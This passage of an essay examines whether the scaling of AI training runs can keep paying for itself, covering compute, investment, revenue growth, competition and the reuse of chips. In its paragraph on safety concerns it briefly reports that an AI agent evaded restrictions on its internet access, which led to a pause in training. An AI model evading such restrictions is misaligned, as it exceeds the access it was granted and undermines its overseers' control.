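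Ord called this a bad scaling relationship, but it measures error, which is not what customers buy. In Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI, the time horizon grew about as fast as the company's research and training compute, so each doubling of compute came with a rough doubling of task length. Some of that gain came from better algorithms. As with telescopes and colliders, the returns to size depend heavily on the measure of output chosen.

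Even a proportional increase in task length may not pay for itself. A contributor to the discussion with Ord pointed out that if people earn a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, so it cannot justify more than twice the cost. The contributor thought this too simple, though, because a model that can finish a whole project may save its customer the cost of hiring and supervising someone, while one that finishes half may save nothing.

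### Signs of each possible ending

If investors were withdrawing, large technology companies would cut their capital budgets and AI developers would have trouble raising money or borrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) instead reports that the largest data-centre owners were on course to spend 770 billion dollars in 2026 and more than 1 trillion in 2027. Investors do have limits. They and chip makers reacted with disbelief in 2024 when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought 7 trillion dollars for AI infrastructure. *Slowdown After 2028*, another LessWrong post, argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take until around 2050.

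If large training runs did not work, the signs would be falling utilisation, abandoned runs or expensive models no better than cheap ones. Berg and Ho noted that GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected, and OpenAI then appears to have used a smaller run for GPT-5. This is weak evidence of a reliability problem, since OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to improve its models. Owners are still building much larger clusters, but they can also use them to serve customers, so the construction does not prove that the largest runs work well.

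Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, was mainly concerned about disappointing revenue and warned of an "economic winter" for AI. Revenue has since grown rapidly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from 13 billion dollars to over 40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from 1 billion to 9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

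Revenue on this scale makes an early collapse in demand unlikely, but the largest runs may still be unprofitable. OpenAI's revenue and its spending on computing have both roughly tripled in a year, so any gap between them would triple too. Revenue growth also has to slow eventually. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling every year, it would pass 1 trillion dollars a year in 2029, or more than 3 per cent of today's US GDP. Revenue could therefore keep rising and still disappoint investors who had planned for it to keep tripling.

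Smaller models and other uses of computing are already competing with the largest runs. Customer demand appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Matching an older model also keeps getting cheaper. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold, a developer could reproduce the result of a $500 million run a year later for about $120 million. A specialist at Hugging Face told Meyer that small models could already beat GPT-4 at narrow tasks such as database queries.

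But the same algorithms make a large run more productive, so a developer that wants the best model may still spend as much as it can. If smaller models were displacing the largest ones, the compute used in the largest runs would level off while total AI computing kept growing. Companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* described demand for the largest models as slowing in the early 2020s, but several much larger runs followed, so even a real pause might be temporary.

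Safety concerns also held up large runs in 2026. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. Such concerns can stop training even when a developer has plenty of money and willing customers.

### Whether AI can escape these limits

The best reason to expect AI to differ from the older technologies is that a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and sell its use to any number of customers at once. Unlike the owner of a very large tanker, the developer can serve customers in different places and at different times. A training run that costs $1 billion works out to $100 per customer if there are 10 million customers, and $10 per customer if there are 100 million.

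The chips can also be reused for another run or rented out if a training run fails, whereas the SSC's tunnel was of little use without its magnets. OpenAI argues that these advantages compound, because revenue from better models pays for more computing. Epoch AI estimated that the world's workers earn about 60 trillion dollars a year in total, so a model that could replace even a small part of their work might justify investing trillions.

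Running a copy of a trained model still costs money. According to Epoch AI, reports from December 2025 put Anthropic's revenue for the year at 4.5 billion dollars and its gross margin at 40 per cent. That left 1.8 billion dollars after the cost of serving customers, but Anthropic spent 4.1 billion on computing for research and training. At that margin, it would have needed revenue of more than 10 billion dollars to cover that computing alone. Its sales have since grown well past that level, but its spending has also grown.

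Competitors can also catch up before a run has paid for itself. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. To recover $1 billion in four months, a developer would need to earn money from the model at a rate of $3 billion a year after the cost of serving it. If it had two years, it would need $0.5 billion a year. Customers do not all switch immediately, so a developer probably has longer than four months, but cheap copies of a rival's model limit what it can charge for its own.

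Being able to reuse chips protects their owner best when only one run fails. If demand for AI fell generally, many owners would try to rent out their chips at once, and rents would fall, just as freight rates did when there were too many tankers for the available cargo. The chips would also keep losing value as newer ones became available.
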